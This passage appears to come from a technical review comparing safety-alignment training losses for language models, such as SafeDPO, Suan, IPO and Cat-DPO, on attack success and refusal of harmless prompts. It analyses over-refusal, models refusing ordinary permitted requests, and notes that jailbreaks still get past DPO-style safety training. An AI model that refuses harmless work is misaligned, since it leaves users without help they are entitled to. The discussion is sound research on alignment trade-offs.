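The abstract claims "superior safety alignment", but attacks succeeded less often with SafeDPO than with Suan on all eight models and all four sets of harmful prompts. Attacks on HarmBench succeeded twice as often with Suan, but it refused fewer than half as many harmless prompts as SafeDPO, a compromise that many developers would prefer.

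The results in the table fit the idea that a loss causes over-refusal when it keeps pushing the two responses in a pair apart without limit. DPO and SafeDPO have no finite target for a pair with one label, and both refused many harmless prompts, while IPO and Suan have finite targets and refused few. DPO refused more than SafeDPO even though DPO has no explicit ban or margin.

The comparison probably makes SafeDPO look worse than it is. Some of its runs damaged the model. Gemma-2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 64% to 33% (guessing would give about 25%). Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned τ on three of the benchmarks they report, but kept the published defaults for the other methods. They also trained small add-on weights for quantised models at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, while Kim and colleagues used 10⁻⁶. A margin of 10 may be too large under those conditions.

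### No threshold, two labels

A ban on unsafe answers gives developers no way to trade a little safety for fewer needless refusals. A developer who would accept unsafe answers 1% of the time can write that into an expected-cost constraint, but can't specify it in SafeDPO. The trained model will still give some unsafe answers. In tests on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the cost model rated between 95.5% and 97.9% of responses safe. Those rates are steady, but they resulted from β, Δ, the data and the length of training rather than from a target set by developers.

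Binary labels also put mild and severe harms in the same class. A response just over the safety threshold loses little under a cost model, because its cost is just above zero, but loses all credit for helpfulness under a ban. Borderline labels therefore become very important, yet annotators in the Safe RLHF project agreed on safety only about two thirds of the time.

A single safety label can also hide differences between types of harm. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cat-DPO* that a model can look safe on average but remain fairly unsafe in a minority of categories. Suppose test prompts were spread equally across the 14 categories in the Safe RLHF guidelines. A model that responded unsafely 2% of the time in 13 categories and 17% of the time in the last would have an overall unsafe rate of about 3%, close to SafeDPO's.

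Cat-DPO sets a constraint for each category and gives each its own adaptive safety margin within a DPO-style loss. If a category's safety labels are consistent, a margin doesn't change the ideal policy, so different margins mainly change how much training effort each category receives. That could still be useful because training never fully reaches the ideal policy. But adjusting a margin for each category brings back much of the work of adjusting a multiplier, and it requires enough data to evaluate each category separately. The 798 test responses in the SafeDPO experiments would leave only 57 per category.

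### Limits set only by the choice of pairs

The simplest approach leaves DPO unchanged and limits harm only through the preference data. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes this approach, pairing a refusal as the preferred response with a harmful answer as the rejected one. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) describes the same kind of training on safe and harmful responses, and gives Llama 3 as an example of a large training pipeline that adopted DPO.

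Such pairs can fail to penalise a model for refusing everything. If the data for the three-response example contained only comparisons in which the refusal C beats the unsafe answer A, a policy that always refuses and the best policy under the ban, which gives the safe and helpful answer B 73% of the time, would both reach the lowest possible loss. The data would also need pairs in which B beats C to favour the second policy. Likewise, to discourage refusals of harmless prompts, developers need pairs in which a helpful answer beats a refusal.

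The mix of preference pairs gives only crude control over the refusal rate. Suppose a model can't distinguish certain harmless prompts from dangerous ones, and the reference policy refuses half of them. If refusal is the preferred response in a share q of the pairs, the refusal rate that minimises the DPO loss has log-odds of log(q/(1 − q))/β. With β = 1, the rate equals q. With β = 0.1, raising q from 40% to 60% raises the rate from 1.7% to 98.3%. Stopping training early would make this change smaller.

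Training with a reward offers a more direct way to treat harmful and harmless prompts differently. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) prioritises safety on harmful prompts. On harmless ones, it uses the minimum of the safety, utility and honesty scores, so a refusal that scores 1, 0.1 and 1 receives 0.1 instead of the average, 0.7. It also applies a KL penalty only on harmless prompts, so the policy can change freely where its old answers were dangerous.

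None of these pairwise losses guarantees that a model will never give a harmful response. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues suggesting that DPO teaches a model to bypass harmful behaviour learned in pretraining but doesn't remove it. This would help explain why jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, still work. Even without a jailbreak, if a model responds harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, someone who samples 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.
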